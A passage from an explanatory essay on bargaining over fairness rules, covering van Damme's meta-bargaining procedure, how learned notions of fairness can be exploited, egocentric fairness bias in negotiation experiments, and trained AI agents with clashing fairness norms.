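Economists have studied what happens when the players propose rules instead of deals. Van Damme (1986) describes the best-known version in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. Each player names a bargaining rule and claims what that rule would give it. If the claims are incompatible, the procedure removes every deal that gives a player more than it claimed. The players then apply the same rules to the remaining deals, and so on.

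Suppose player 1 names Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and player 2 names Nash's. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Player 1 claims 6.67 and player 2 claims 8, which they can't both have.
2. The procedure removes every deal that gives player 1 more than 6.67 or player 2 more than 8. Nash's rule still picks (6, 8). Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule depends on each player's best remaining deal, so it now picks (6.25, 7.5), and player 1's claim falls to 6.25.
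3. The procedure removes deals that give player 1 more than 6.25, and player 1's claim falls to 6.10.
4. The claim keeps falling towards 6, so the players end up at (6, 8).

Player 1 would have got the same 6 by naming Nash's rule. If both players had named Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, player 2 would have got 6.67, so it would have done better by switching to Nash's. Van Damme proves that only Nash's rule is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem.

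The proof limits which rules the players may name. A rule must pick a deal on the frontier, give the same result whatever units the players use, and treat players in identical positions identically. It must also be risk-sensitive, meaning that a player never does worse because its opponent is more averse to risk. These conditions exclude the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, whose results depend on the units. They can still allow more than one deal, and van Damme shows that the allowed deals form an unbroken stretch of the frontier.

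*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes this limit. Its procedure lets the players name any bargaining rule, works for any number of players, and still favours Nash's solution. Economists have also derived Nash's solution from a game in which two very patient players take turns making offers. If any rule stands out to designers who have read the same economics, Nash's is a good candidate.

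However, van Damme's procedure favors Nash's rule in the example. Player 1 objected to Nash's rule because it ignores deals nobody ends up choosing. The procedure removes such deals, which reduces the claims of a player whose rule takes them into account but leaves the claims of a player using Nash's rule unchanged. Someone who shares player 1's objection therefore has no reason to accept the procedure.

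Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found another flaw in the procedure, which can end below the Pareto frontier. For instance, if each player names the rule that favours the other, player 1 claims 6 and player 2 claims 6.67. The claims are compatible, so each player gets what they claimed, although both could have had more. Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified procedure that leads to the same conclusion about Nash's rule and has better properties.

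Other modifications lead to different rules. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes a variant of a different procedure, due to Chun, in which only the egalitarian rule is always an equilibrium choice. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn study a game in which players make claims and can back them with ultimatums. Compatible claims lead to Nash's solution if the players can't revise them, while free revision leads to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution.

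| Procedure | Result in the running example |
|---|---|
| Van Damme's contest between rules | (6, 8) |
| Claims that the players can't revise | (6, 8) |
| Claims that the players can revise freely | (6.67, 6.67) |
| The modified version of Chun's procedure | (6.67, 6.67) |

Player 2 would choose one of the first two procedures and player 1 one of the last two, so they would still be arguing over two-thirds of a unit for player 1. A contest between rules can settle the dispute only if something else, such as a law or an industry standard, has already determined which contest to hold.

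### Learning from refusals

Agents might also converge through experience. The children in Yudkowsky's *planecrash* play the game repeatedly and refuse fewer offers as they come to share an idea of fairness. A critic of the 2024 extension asked whether an agent should change its notion of fairness because others keep refusing it. An agent that does so might become exploitable again, but one that never does could lose a lot. A simple division of money leaves little to disagree about, but a complicated negotiation may involve so many separate judgements that agents with fixed notions would hardly ever agree.

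Even if a responder revises its notion of fairness slowly, the proposer has a reason to demand too much. Suppose two agents divide $10 repeatedly, and the responder starts by considering $5 fair for the proposer. After each refusal, it moves that figure a tenth of the way towards the refused demand. Under the acceptance-probability rule with Yudkowsky's exponent of 1.01, demanding $9 costs the proposer an average of about three cents compared with a fair offer. But the responder has a 45 per cent chance of refusing, which would raise the share it considers fair for the proposer to $5.40. On average, the demand therefore gains the proposer 18 cents on every later offer. If the proposer keeps demanding $9, the responder will consider $7.61 fair for the proposer after ten refusals.

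The responder could try to restore the deterrent by refusing more often, but more refusals also mean more revision. If the proposer will make ten more offers, then to deter the demand for $9 the responder can accept it at most 20 per cent of the time, instead of 55. With thirteen or more offers to come, even certain refusal won't deter the proposer, because one refusal costs it $5 and thirteen later offers at 40 cents extra bring in $5.20.

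Defenders of the rule answered the critic by distinguishing two cases in which an agent might revise its notion of fairness. Children may learn from a refusal how much effort a task takes somebody else, which is a good reason to change their estimate of a fair share. An agent dealing with strangers whose values are very different should probably not revise its notion at all, and certainly not towards a division that treats the two sides unequally. This advice is sensible when the disagreement is about facts, but it doesn't help player 1 and player 2, who agree on all the facts and follow different rules.

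In the discussion of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a reader who thought that revising in response to others made an agent "trivially exploitable" asked whether it could adapt to the population as a whole instead. This would protect it better. If the responder in the example averaged over a thousand proposers, a greedy proposer would raise its own future payoffs by a tiny fraction of a cent per offer, less than its greed costs. The responder would still be vulnerable to a designer that controls many of the proposers. A company whose agents made half of all offers could shift the average and collect half of the benefit.

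### People who read the same case

People often judge fairness in their own favour even when they have identical information. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25, and subjects had to say what another who had worked ten hours should get. Subjects who imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined that the other person had said $30.29.

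Such judgements can prevent deals. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students to negotiate over a traffic accident. One student in each pair represented a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other represented the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded on that evidence, with a reward for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. The pairs then had half an hour to settle, and each student paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied. The results counted towards the students' grades.

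The researchers asked about half the pairs to write down the weaknesses of their own case before they began.

| | No list of weaknesses (26 pairs) | List of weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between the two guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Across both groups, the guesses of pairs that settled differed by an average of $6,562, compared with $41,800 for the ten pairs that didn't. The students had good reason to guess accurately, so they probably believed their guesses. In the team's earlier research, just telling people about the bias made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

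The experiment was small, and the instruction to list weaknesses may have hinted at the behaviour the researchers wanted. Another simple remedy did not remove a similar bias in law students who had spent 40 minutes or less on a case as advocates.

The evidence for the bias itself is broader. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people bargain under the threat of strikes costly to both sides. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' judgements of fairness favoured themselves more. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people weighing information selectively, and also found it among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

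Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues reported in 1995 that pairs reached an impasse more often if they learned which side they were on before they judged the evidence. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019).

These experiments are about people, but people choose the notions of fairness they build into their agents. A designer who knows an agent will act for buyers may sincerely settle on a rule that suits buyers. The agent will then apply that rule more consistently than any person would, and nothing in its code will reveal bad faith. The experiments suggest that designers would agree more often if they chose a rule before knowing which side their agents would be on. Asking them to write down the best arguments against their own rule might also help.

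### Agents that learned different norms

Stastny and colleagues provide the most direct test of clashing notions of fairness among artificial agents. In the more elaborate of their two bargaining games, a red player and a blue player move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. The players can collect a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together. A "disagreement" coin goes only to the player of the matching colour. Their combined payoff is largest if they always collect the cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from it. A rule that counts inequality as well as the total therefore sometimes lets the other player take a disagreement coin.

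The researchers trained some agents to maximise the total and others to balance the total against inequality. Each agent also learned to punish a partner that stopped cooperating. They then paired agents that had trained separately and scored each pair under both rules, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best possible result, and kept the higher score.

| First player's rule | Second player maximises the total | Second player also counts inequality | Second player accepts either |
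|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Also counts inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they exchanged rules, probably because the rules clash only when each favours the player that holds it. If the player who gains more from the cooperation coin wants to reduce inequality, it will tolerate its partner occasionally taking a disagreement coin, and a partner that cares only about the total won't insist on taking one. In the opposite arrangement, one player takes coins it considers its due and the other treats this as cheating. The researchers did observe agents punishing partners that were only following a different impartial rule.

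Most of the lost score came back when just one player was flexible. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player accepted either rule, and to 0.91 when the first player did. The researchers prove that some trade-off between reaching agreement and resisting exploitation is unavoidable. If the other player's rule is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by abandoning it while the other follows it, then a player that follows its own rule instead can't get more than the other player's rule would have given it. In the running example, this limits player 1 to 6 and player 2 to 6.67.

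That limit is exactly the mutual-cap outcome. If two agents always do better than this when their rules clash, someone can gain by abandoning a rule, so the agents are exploitable. The proof doesn't show how to reach the limit, and agents that punish each other for following different rules can end up far below it.

The researchers suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use, so that they might resolve their initial disagreements. One of them, Clifton, has since worked with DiGiovanni on safe Pareto improvements, which require no shared notion of fairness. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni argues that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on a fair division, and plans to test whether current language models make commitments that would rule out such improvements. Informal trials so far suggest that the models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when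 given a lot of background material.

The six language models that Araujo and Uhlig questioned showed little sign of sharing a notion of fairness, even though language models learn from much the same human writing. The smallest shares they would accept ranged from almost nothing to nearly half. Because every minimum was below half, any two of these models could still agree on a split.
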